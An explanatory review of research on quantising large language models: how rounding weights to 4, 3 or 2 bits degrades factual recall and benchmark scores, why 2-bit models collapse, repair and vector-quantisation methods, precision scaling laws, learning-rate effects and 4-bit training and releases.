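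The text itself contains little information about the precision of the model that produced it. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) collected answers to 3,000 questions from four models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They fed each answer back into the 16-bit model and trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations to identify the original precision. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

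Training a model to judge the text directly helped only with comparisons. When shown answers from all three precisions side by side, the model picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but it still confused 8-bit answers with 16-bit ones. When given a single answer, it was right about 38% of the time.

Asking a model whether it has been quantised does not work either. Izawa and colleagues asked each build 240 variants of questions such as "Are you quantized?" The 8-bit builds replied much as the 16-bit ones did. Some 4-bit builds replied differently, but the differences were not consistent across models or quantisation methods, and letting a model see its own earlier answer did not help. A customer can't tell whether a host is serving a quantised model by reading one reply or by asking the model.

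Izawa and colleagues gave the three versions identical prompts and trained a classifier to identify the precision from their activations. It was nearly 100% accurate straight after the first quantised layer. Even rounding to 8 bits, which hardly affects what the model writes, clearly changes its activations.

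## Why 4-bit models lose accuracy and 2-bit models collapse

In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPTQ did little harm to Llama-2-7B at 4 bits but made it collapse at 2 bits. Rounding errors are larger at 2 bits, but it isn't obvious whether the 2-bit failure is a more severe form of the 4-bit one or a different kind of failure. *The Cost of Compression* (2023) examined how pruning and quantisation affect the knowledge stored in a model. In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared the activations of original and quantised models to find out where facts are lost.

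Quantisation can cause two kinds of failure. In signal degradation, typical at 4 bits, the model still carries out the right computation, but errors add up until it ranks a wrong answer above the right one. In computation collapse, observed at 2 bits, the attention and feed-forward blocks stop working properly and the information disappears in the first few layers. The evidence for this distinction is good for the common methods tested, but some newer methods avoid collapse at 2 bits.

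### A test of factual recall

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, which they quantised with GPTQ using one scale per 128 weights. They took facts from Pararel, a dataset covering 39 kinds of relation, and turned each into a prompt for the model to complete, such as "The capital of France is". The subject's position in these prompts is known, so they could compare activations at the same point in the original and quantised models.

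At 16 bits, Llama completed 7,777 prompts correctly. The 4-bit copy got 2,116 (27%) of those wrong, although its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 61.4%. The 4-bit copies of Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each lost about 12% of the original model's correct answers. These counts leave out any facts that only the 4-bit copy got right, so the net losses may be smaller. The 2-bit copy of Llama got almost everything wrong. Most of the internal measurements use the 2,116 facts that the 4-bit copy of Llama lost.

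### Where the right answer goes

The simplest measurement is the rank of the right answer when all tokens are sorted by probability. At 4 bits, the right answer usually slipped from first place to somewhere in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model wrote common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. Zhou and colleagues call this almost random guessing, but a random order of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would put the right answer near 64,000th place on average. The 2-bit model probably still ranks common tokens above rare ones.

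The logit lens shows whether the answer appears at any point inside the model. It takes the model's final step, which produces the token probabilities, and applies it to the vector after an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax( W × h(l) )

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities. If "Paris" is likely at layer 20, the model has computed the answer by then. If it is unlikely, the information may be missing or in a form that only later layers can convert into a word.

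In the 4-bit model, the right answer emerged in the middle and later layers even when the final output was wrong. It had a lower probability than in the original model, and another token became more probable near the end. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer.

### Replacing activations with clean ones

Activation patching tests whether the later layers of a quantised model can still use correct information. The experimenter runs a prompt through the original model and saves the residual-stream vector at one layer and token. The quantised model then processes the same prompt, with the saved vector replacing its own at that layer and token. If the right answer becomes more likely, the layers that follow can still use the information in the vector.

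At 4 bits, patching helped most in the early layers, at the last token of the subject's name, the position where earlier research had found that models retrieve facts. At 2 bits, patching there had little effect because the clean vector then passed through damaged layers that didn't carry its information to the output.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting vectors to zero and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, while the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern. The 2-bit result is weak evidence, because that probability was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

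### Scattered attention and wrong neurons

An attention head that works properly often concentrates on a few tokens. Attention entropy measures how spread out its attention is:

E = −( Σ a(i) × log₂ a(i) ) / log₂ n

Here a(i) is the share of attention that goes to token i, and n is the number of tokens available. If a head splits its attention equally among four available tokens, E is 1. If it gives one of them 85% and the others 5% each, E is 0.42. The 4-bit model's entropy was only slightly above the original's, while the 2-bit model's was high in every layer. A head can also concentrate on the wrong token, which entropy doesn't measure, so Zhou and colleagues compared the attention shares themselves. The 2-bit model's shares differed from the original's much more than the 4-bit model's did.

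They then looked at the feed-forward blocks. Llama's version has a gate, an extra matrix that controls how strongly each neuron responds:

h = SiLU( W_gate x ) ⊙ ( W_up x )

Here x is the incoming vector, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of h is one neuron's activation. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so 3 becomes 2.86 and −3 becomes −0.14. A rounding error that flips the sign of a large gate input can therefore switch a neuron on or off.

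At 2 bits, more than 30% of the gate inputs had the wrong sign, compared with the 50% expected from random signs. Flips near zero have little effect, since SiLU turns 0.1 into about 0.05 and −0.1 into about −0.05. The overlap of active neurons is therefore a useful second check. Zhou and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the strongest activations in each model, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

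At 2 bits, the overlap was about 0.1. If each set has 100 neurons, they share about 18, compared with about one for two random sets. The 2-bit model was therefore mostly using the wrong neurons. Its feed-forward block's output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the original's (cosine similarity near zero). At 4 bits, the overlap remained high and the cosine similarity was about 0.8, even on facts that the model got wrong.

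Another measurement by Zhou and colleagues is less convincing. They compared the main directions of the quantisation error with those of the original activations, found an alignment of about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits, and concluded that 2-bit errors directly interfere with the model's most important features. But some of this alignment is automatic, because the error is the quantised activations minus the original ones. Even if the quantised activations had nothing in common with the originals, the error would still contain the originals with their sign reversed.

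The contrast also appeared with AWQ. At 2 bits, AWQ flipped nearly 80% of gate signs in the middle layers. Random signs would produce flips only about 50% of the time, so these errors can't be purely random.

Tests beyond factual recall show what happens between 4 and 2 bits. These are Llama-3.1-8B's accuracies in per cent:

| Precision | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 bits | 61.4 | 51.3 |
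| 3 bits | 49.1 | 10.2 |
| 2 bits | 24.2 | 1.0 |

At 3 bits, the main directions of the activations were still partly intact in the deeper layers, which fits signal degradation. But the model had lost more than four fifths of its score on GSM8K's word problems, so signal degradation can make a model useless for a task even without computation collapse.

### Repairing a 4-bit model

To find where accuracy is lost, Zhou and colleagues quantised the first layer to 4 bits, then the first two, and so on, leaving the remaining layers at 16 bits. Accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers in Llama and Mistral, but declined smoothly across the whole model in Qwen and Gemma.

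They then tried a two-stage repair that involved no training. For Llama and Mistral, they stored the first two layers in 8 bits, which raised the average precision to 4.25 bits. For Qwen and Gemma, where the average was 4.1 bits, they gave extra precision to weights with high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest.

The second stage was for right answers that emerged inside the model but lost out near the end. It found the layer where the logit lens gave the most confident prediction and multiplied that layer's logits by a factor α. The table shows the percentage of lost facts that each model recovered:

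| Model | Extra precision | Extra precision and amplification | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 75.2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 81.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 79.9 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 64.1 | 2 |

These figures make the repair look somewhat better than it is. They cover only facts that the 4-bit copy got wrong, so the starting score is zero and the repair cannot lose any right answers. Using AWQ in place of GPTQ, with no repair, gave the right answer for 28.2% of Llama's lost facts. Some of the recovery probably comes from near-ties that any change to the model might have tipped the other way. Still, the repair's 67.9% is much higher, which supports the view that most of the information was still there.

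Independent work also suggests that errors build up in the activations. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, tested four models with 3-bit and 4-bit methods on 10,000 web documents. Different methods tended to fail on the same documents, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.82.

Documents with a small residual stream in the original model's later layers tended to have larger errors after quantisation. Chang and colleagues trace this to the normalisation step before each feed-forward block, which rescales the vector and shrinks its largest outliers. Vectors with fewer outliers start smaller but come out of this step larger, which amplifies the effect of errors in the weights that follow.

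Restoring late weights to full precision hardly helped. On the documents with the largest errors, a 3-bit Mistral model with 12 billion parameters had a perplexity of 8.67, compared with 5.60 for the original. Returning its last seven layers to 16 bits lowered its perplexity only to 8.05. A 3-bit Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 11.02, compared with 5.62 for the original. Restoring its gate weights lowered this to 10.45, but supplying clean inputs to the gates in the upper half of the model lowered it to 6.53. By the later layers, the accumulated error in the activations did more harm than the rounding of the gate weights.

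Chang and colleagues' results also complicate Migdał's finding that quantisation removes obscure facts first. In a 3-bit Mistral model, accuracy fell most on questions about moderately popular subjects and least on the most obscure and most famous ones. The original model probably answered few of the obscure questions correctly, so its accuracy on them could not fall much.

Protecting a few layers may not be the best use of extra bits. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) quantised nine models to 4 bits by simple rounding, with one scale per row of each weight matrix. They then raised the layers to 8 bits one at a time and measured how much accuracy each change recovered across 22 tasks. On average, recovering three quarters of the lost accuracy required raising about half the layers.

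Using 0.146 extra bits per weight to add a scale for every 128 weights recovered 33–79% of the loss in the eight models where this was possible. Using the same number of extra bits on the most helpful layers recovered only 3–55%. Zhou and colleagues had started with a scale for every 128 weights, so their repair added to this improvement.

Early layers mattered most in Llama in both studies, but the results for Qwen3-8B differed. Zhou and colleagues found the damage spread evenly across its layers, while Hu and Ramachandran recovered nearly all of the loss by protecting three layers. The two studies used different rounding methods and tests, so a model's weak points may depend on both.

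### Why the same repairs fail at 2 bits

Zhou and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test at 2 bits, using the 5,661 facts that Llama had still got right at 4 bits. With only the first layer at 2 bits and the rest at 16, Llama got 65.5% of them right. With the first two layers at 2 bits it got 41.7% right, with four 10.7%, and with six 2.5%, so the remaining layers, about 26 of them, could not make up for the damage to the first six.

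They also quantised one kind of weight at a time. An attention head uses query and key weights to decide which tokens are relevant, value weights to extract information from them, and output weights to write it back to the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of the 2,116 harder facts that Llama got right when only the named part was quantised:

| Part | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
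| All attention weights | 53.9 | 9.4 |
| Query and key | 89.7 | 48.9 |
| Value | 54.4 | 21.1 |
| Output | 88.6 | 41.5 |
| All feed-forward weights | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| Gate and up | 70.7 | 4.8 |
| Down (final matrix) | 49.6 | 4.2 |

No part of the model works well at 2 bits, but the query and key weights, which direct attention, hold up better than the rest. The scattered attention in the full 2-bit model may therefore come largely from corrupted inputs, and less from damage to those weights.

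A third experiment kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and quantised only the later ones to 2 bits. The vectors stayed close to the original (cosine similarity above 0.9) until they reached the 2-bit layers, where the similarity dropped at once. This is the clearest evidence for a separate kind of failure, because a slow build-up of error alone should have taken at least a few layers to degrade good inputs.

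Extra precision for selected weights had worked at 4 bits but did not fix the 2-bit models. Neither did EoRA, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix. Zhou and colleagues infer from these failures that a collapsed model needs its parts rebuilt, for example by fine-tuning.

### Measuring signal against noise

The same group offered a more general account in August 2026. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantised copies of ten models on up to 11 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of above-chance performance that GPTQ copies of Qwen3 kept:

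| Precision | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 bits | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Larger models did better at 4 and 3 bits, but size barely helped at 2 bits. The quantisation method mattered most in the step from 4 to 3 bits, where the median drop was 43.7 percentage points for simple rounding, 12.7 for GPTQ, 10.8 for AWQ and 5.9 for SpQR, which stores sensitive weights at higher precision.

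To explain these differences, the August paper compares the strength of the original activations (the signal) with the error that quantisation adds (the noise). The signal-to-noise ratio is ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal energy over noise energy, in decibels (dB). For the error that one set of quantised weights introduces, the ratio splits into three parts:

SNR = M + S − N

M compares the size of the original weights with the size of their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the task's activations excite the original weights, and N measures how strongly they excite the errors. Quantisation does less harm when M and S are high and N is low.

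If two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, have inputs of sizes 1 and 10 that vary independently, the signal energy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.25. A rounding error of 0.05 in the first weight has an energy of 0.0025, which gives a signal-to-error ratio of 32 dB. The same error in the second weight has an energy of 0.25, which gives 12 dB. M and S are the same in both cases, so the 20 dB difference comes entirely from N.

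Using fewer bits mainly lowers M. The method changes both M and N, and the task changes S and N. GSM8K had the lowest ratio of the three texts tested, mainly because its activations amplified the rounding errors more.

A second formula describes how errors accumulate:

R(l+1) ≈ G(l) × R(l) + Q(l)

R(l) is the noise relative to the signal entering layer l, Q(l) is the new noise that layer adds, and G(l) is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the noise it receives. If each of 32 layers adds 0.001, the total is 0.032 when G is 1 in every layer, about 0.20 when G is 1.1, and about 0.01 when G is 0.9. In the 3-bit Qwen3 models, smaller models tended to amplify errors in their middle layers, while larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or reduced them slightly.

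### How well the ratio predicts losses

Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantised models that differed in one respect and checked whether the copy with the higher ratio also kept more of its performance. It did in 98.3% of pairs that differed only in the number of bits, but simply choosing the copy with more bits would probably have worked about as well. The result for pairs that differed in method is more impressive: the copy with the higher ratio kept more of its performance in 87–89% of them.

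For models of different sizes, the result depended on how the researchers summarised the ratio. When they used a typical channel (one entry of the activation vector) in each layer, the ratio identified the better copy in 88–89% of pairs. This fell to 47.7%, no better than chance, when they used the total energy across all channels, because a few very large activations can dominate the total. The test also checked only which copy did better, so it doesn't show that the ratio can predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

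The accumulation formula closely matched the measured noise, with a log-scale R² of 0.98 on HellaSwag and 0.92 on GSM8K (1 would be a perfect fit). This shows that the formula leaves out little of importance. But the researchers measured G and Q in the same quantised models whose total noise they were reconstructing, so the match doesn't show that the formula can predict the noise in a model nobody has measured.

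This account describes a gradual change, whereas the April study describes two distinct failures. With evenly spaced values, going from 4 bits to 2 makes each step five times as wide, so the squared error rises roughly 25-fold, or 14 dB. That calculation doesn't predict a sudden change at 2 bits. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* also found that the internal features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B degraded gradually. Even at 6 bits, 48.7% of Gemma's features had degraded, though none had been destroyed.

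The two accounts are compatible if noise rises gradually but gates and attention heads fail once it is too large. At 3 bits, most of the noise in the later layers came from earlier ones. At 2 bits, a single layer may add enough noise to ruin good inputs, as the April experiment suggests. Neither study tested precisions between 3 and 2 bits, so their results can't show whether the change is sudden or just steep.

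Both studies quantised only weights. *PhaseQuant* (2026) describes a separate problem that arises when activations are rounded too. A very large addition to the residual stream acts as an outlier, so rounding may erase the smaller values that earlier layers had stored there.

### 2-bit models that avoid collapse

GPTQ and AWQ are scalar methods, which round each weight to one of a few values. Vector methods round several weights together. VPTQ, for example, divides weights into groups of eight and replaces each group with the closest entry in a list of 65,536. Storing the entry's position in the list takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. The entries can follow the patterns in the weights more closely than the four fixed values per weight that a scalar method allows at 2 bits.

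*Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, the model at the centre of the April study. At about 2 bits, the better of two training-free scalar methods averaged 29.0% on seven question-answering tests, no better than guessing. A vector method called YAQA averaged 65.1%, compared with 73.1% for the original model. YAQA used slightly more storage than the scalar method, at about 2.26 bits per weight rather than 2.125.

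Sukthanker and colleagues conclude that the collapse at 2 bits is mainly a failure of representation, but their measurements of the weights only partly support this. For Llama, the squared error was 25% of the squared weights with simple rounding, 11.8% with the best possible scalar values and 8.0% with an eight-weight codebook. These correspond to M values of about 6, 9 and 11 dB, so choosing better values accounted for more of the improvement than grouping the weights.

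Scalar methods that use more optimisation also avoid collapse. *GSQ* (2026) reports that its scalar method, which learns which value to assign to each weight, closes most of the gap to vector methods. In Sukthanker and colleagues' tests, this method averaged 57.0% on Llama, well above guessing but eight points below YAQA. EfficientQAT, which trains the quantised model, reached 62.4%. *FidelityQ* (2026) also reports strong results from a scalar method at 2 bits.

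A quantised model can avoid collapse and still lose much of its accuracy. On mathematics and programming, YAQA's best average on Llama was 26.6%, compared with 42.9% for the original model. With ordinary web text as calibration data, the average was only 9.6%. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B lost much less with the same kind of calibration data, falling from 61.8% to 54.0%.

Very small models can lose their knowledge before they reach 2 bits. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models of up to 50 million parameters on invented biographies so they could calculate how much information each model had stored. The post-training methods they tested preserved no measurable knowledge below 4 bits.

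Models with the same quantisation label can fail differently. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models in heavily compressed GGUF files, labelled Q2, could still write and define rare words. Some failed completely, including a Qwen2.5-3B build that produced strings of digits, which resembles computation collapse. Others could still write words they could no longer define, which is closer to signal degradation.

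## How training affects the cost of quantisation

Quantisation can damage two models of the same size by different amounts, even with the same method and number of bits, because their developers trained them differently. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the damage grows with the amount of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Later work attributes much of this growth to how developers lower the learning rate, a choice they can change. Several developers now round the weights during training and release the model at about 4 bits per weight.

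### The precision scaling law

Researchers who study training usually report a model's loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from quantities such as model size.

Kumar and colleagues trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them with GPTQ. They fitted the added loss with

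δ = C × ( D^a / N^b ) × exp( −P / g )

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantisation. C, a, b and g are fitted constants. The fitted value of a is 0.51, so doubling the training text multiplies the added loss by 1.42. With b at 0.34, doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.79. With g at 0.59, removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The formula fitted the measurements closely (R² of 0.97), and the same pattern appeared with AWQ and with simple rounding.

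More text also improves the model before quantisation. The loss of the original follows

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where A, B, α, β and E are also fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. With Kumar and colleagues' constants, a 30-million-parameter model has a loss of 3.98 after 2.6 billion tokens and 3.72 after 26 billion. Suppose that rounding the first of these to 4 bits adds 0.03. The law then gives:

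| Training tokens | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 3.98 | 4.01 | 4.14 |
| 26 billion | 3.72 | 3.82 | 4.24 |

At 4 bits, longer training still helps, although quantisation cancels about a quarter of the gain. At 3 bits, the model with ten times the training is worse than the one that stopped early. Past a certain point, each further training token increases the loss added by quantisation by more than it reduces the original model's loss. In this example, that point comes at about 6 billion tokens for 3 bits and 32 billion for 4 bits. Adding one bit multiplies that number of tokens by about 5.4, while doubling the model's size multiplies it by only 1.3.

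Kumar and colleagues saw such an upturn in their own runs at high ratios of tokens to parameters. They calculate that reaching it at 8 bits would take an unrealistic amount of text. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect a noticeable effect at around 5 bits and a dominant one below that. Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed training budget, and Llama-2-7B on about 260. This difference may be one reason Llama-3-8B lost more than Llama-2-7B under pruning, though the two models also differ in other ways.

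These results are hard to extend to commercial models, because the models were small and Kumar and colleagues measured loss but no task scores. They also trained larger models, of up to about 1.7 billion parameters, but mainly to test predictions about the precision used during training. If the fitted exponents held, the loss added by quantisation would be 45% higher for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, but that is a lot to infer from models with fewer than 220 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues say that the trends matter more than the fitted numbers.

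### More text or a lower learning rate?

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training so that the weights settle. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over most of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that learning-rate decay explains most of what Kumar and colleagues attributed to data. The researchers quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of six public model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its quantisation error rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for some 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant.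 When the learning rate fell, the error rose sharply, even though the decay covered only a small part of the training text.

They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at several points. The resulting models had similar quantisation errors, although some had seen several times as much text as others. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test at two model sizes. With a cosine schedule, the loss added by quantisation grew with the amount of text, as in the original test. With a constant learning rate and a late decay, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million.

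Under a cosine schedule, a run with ten times the text also spends ten times as many steps at low learning rates, so Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of text and the number of low-rate steps together. They found the same trend with a linear schedule on their smallest model. But a linear schedule also lowers the rate throughout the run, so that check could not separate their effects.

The amount of text may still matter. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which shares a co-author with the scaling-law paper, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model on 12 to 192 billion tokens. Rounding to 4 bits did much more damage after the longest runs, including those that held the learning rate constant until the last 10%. At 192 billion tokens, the model had seen 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 600 for Catalan-Tatjer and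 colleagues' 160-million-parameter model. But when the learning rate decays over the last 10% of training, a longer run also has a longer decay, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

Both groups found that developers can reduce the damage. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs, tripling the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 gave a model that was about as good at 16 bits and better after quantisation. Averaging the weights from several points in a run also helped. When the learning rate did not decay, the averaged model was worse at 16 bits than models trained with decay, but it beat all of them at 3 bits.

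Training after pretraining can increase or reduce the damage from quantisation. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, but a later stage devoted to reasoning greatly increased it. Fine-tuning on worked examples and on preferred answers then reduced it again. The damage therefore doesn't depend only on the number of training tokens, which grew at every stage.

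### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then disturbed the weights with random noise of a fixed size instead of quantising them. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more text. With longer training, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose again, and the rise began sooner with stronger noise. Kumar and colleagues found the same turning point for quantisation.

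Longer pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, the public model OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks if it had seen 3 trillion tokens than if it had seen 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not find this in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. The two versions of OLMo-1B came from different points in one run, so their learning rates differed too. In the noise experiments, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the schedule was again a cosine, so longer runs had more steps at low rates.

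The usual explanation is curvature. At the end of training, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley in which height represents loss. If a disturbance moves them a distance d, the loss rises by approximately

½ × k × d²

where k is the curvature of the valley in that direction. With d = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if k is 2 and by 0.04 if k is 8. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature rose sharply as the learning rate fell, closely following the quantisation error. Models trained at higher rates ended up in flatter valleys. Rounding moved their weights further but raised their loss less.

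Watts and colleagues tested this explanation by training for flatness directly. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, works out the correction needed there, and applies that correction to the original weights. For the 60-million-parameter model at high token counts, it cut the loss added by 4-bit quantisation to between a half and a third. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so they also tried using it only at the end of training, for a final 50 billion tokens on an OLMo-2-1B model that had already seen 4 trillion. The model's average benchmark score was 42.9, against 43.2 with the standard recipe, but it lost 40% less of its score when they quantised it to 4 bits.

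The curvature formula is only approximate. When Watts and colleagues applied it to fine-tuned models, it usually predicted more damage than they measured, and it became less accurate after longer pretraining.

Training also gives a model some of its tolerance to rounding. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with untrained ones, whose weights are random. Rounding to 4 bits preserved the weights about equally well in both, but much less error built up in the trained models' activations. In a trained model, the error each block adds tends to point against the error coming in, so the two partly cancel. Removing this cancellation sharply increased the final error. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' result, which concerns how much a model loses as an already long training run gets longer.

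### Rounding during training

Quantisation-aware training lets a model adapt to rounding before deployment. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of each weight. For every prediction, the program rounds the master weights to the permitted low-bit values and computes with those, so the loss includes the damage from rounding. It then updates the master weights.

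The update needs a gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight. Rounding gets in the way, because a small change in a master weight usually leaves the rounded value exactly where it was, which makes the true gradient zero. The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step:

dL/dw ≈ dL/dw′ if w is within the permitted range, and 0 otherwise

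Here w is the master weight and w′ is its rounded value. Suppose the permitted values are 0.05 apart and w is 0.12, which rounds to 0.10. If each training step raises w by 0.002, it reaches 0.126 after three steps and rounds to 0.15. Without the master copy, each step would move the weight from 0.10 to 0.102, which would round back to 0.10.

This approximation can keep a weight jumping between two values. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single weight, a loss of (w′ − 0.25)² and rounding to whole numbers. The best whole number is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. But the gradient pushes the master weight up whenever the rounded weight is 0 and down whenever it is 1. If the master weight starts at 0.5, the rounded weight is 1 on one step in four and 0 on the other three. The average loss is 0.1875, and further training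 doesn't lower it.

In Sukthanker and colleagues' 2-bit tests on Llama-3.1-8B, EfficientQAT, which uses quantisation-aware training, regained about three quarters of the accuracy that the better of two training-free scalar methods had lost. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision lost less when rounded further, though their formula allows for a smaller effect in the other direction, because such models behave as if they had fewer parameters.

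### Training in 4 bits from the start

Rounding only the weights during quantisation-aware training doesn't save computation, because the multiplications still run at high precision. To do that, developers must also round the activations, and usually the gradients. Training this way is harder in 4 bits than in 8. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that 8-bit training works for very large models.

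Most 4-bit training uses floating-point formats with a shared scale. In MXFP4, each block of 32 values shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per value. Before scaling, each value is plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. NVFP4 is similar but uses blocks of 16.

Plain rounding biases gradients because it turns many small ones into zero. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing at random between the two nearest values. If these are 0.10 and 0.15, a gradient of 0.12 becomes 0.15 40% of the time and 0.10 otherwise, so the rounded value still averages 0.12. A random Hadamard transform mixes the values in a block before rounding, which spreads an outlier across all of them. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) describes a 345-million-parameter model that used 4 bits only for computing gradients. Its loss was 2.60 with plain rounding and 2.51 with the Hadamard transform, compared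 with 2.49 at 16 bits.

Kim and colleagues tested 4-bit rounding in the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. They trained a 430-million-parameter Qwen3 model on 12.8 billion tokens. At 16 bits its loss was 3.245. The best 4-bit backward pass raised this to 3.255, a 4-bit forward pass to 3.275, and the best combination of both to 3.280, which is about 3.6% higher perplexity than at 16 bits.

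Whether a larger training budget can make up for this gap is disputed. Kumar and colleagues treat low precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N × ( 1 − exp( −P / g ) )³

Here g is an average of separate constants for weights, activations and stored attention data. By this formula, a developer can compensate for lower precision with a larger model, and the most efficient training precision is 7 or 8 bits at any budget. Kim and colleagues add two terms for errors that neither more parameters nor more text can remove, such as those from the jumping weights. Because these errors stay constant while the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks, the best precision under their law rises with the budget. Their law predicted the loss of larger runs more accurately than earlier laws did, but those runs reached only 0.9 billion parameters.

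The number format may account for part of the disagreement, because Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats, while Kim and colleagues used floating point. In *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed both formats mathematically in a much simpler kind of model. Integer formats have evenly spaced values, so their errors are about equally large for small and large numbers. Floating-point errors grow with the number being rounded. In this analysis, integer errors reduce the effective size of the model, while floating-point errors leave it nearly intact. Both formats also add some error and make the training data less effective.

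Wang and colleagues at the chip maker AMD trained the 20-billion-parameter architecture of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from scratch with simulated MXFP4. Every 200 steps, they found the weights whose rounded value had moved more than four times as far as the master weight, and reset those master weights to the rounded value. This reduced the final loss from 3.3418 to 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 at 16 bits. Training with the resets needed 5% more steps than at 16 bits to reach a loss of 3.34, compared with 20% more without them. But the run covered only about 2.1 billion tokens, or a tenth of a token per parameter. They note that weights that jump in this way tend to do more harm later in training, so the gap could widen in a run of normal length.

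### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers now release their models in low-bit form from the start. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models with 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters. OpenAI rounded the expert weights, over 90% of the total, to MXFP4 during post-training, the stage in which the models learned to reason and use tools. The larger model's file is 60.8 gibibytes, an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter, and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take 234 gigabytes. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

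The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that quantising a finished reasoning model often makes it perform substantially worse because its answers are so long. The company therefore used quantisation-aware training during post-training and stored the expert weights as 4-bit integers, which roughly doubled generation speed. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, the model file is 594 gigabytes, compared with about a terabyte for the earlier K2 Instruct.

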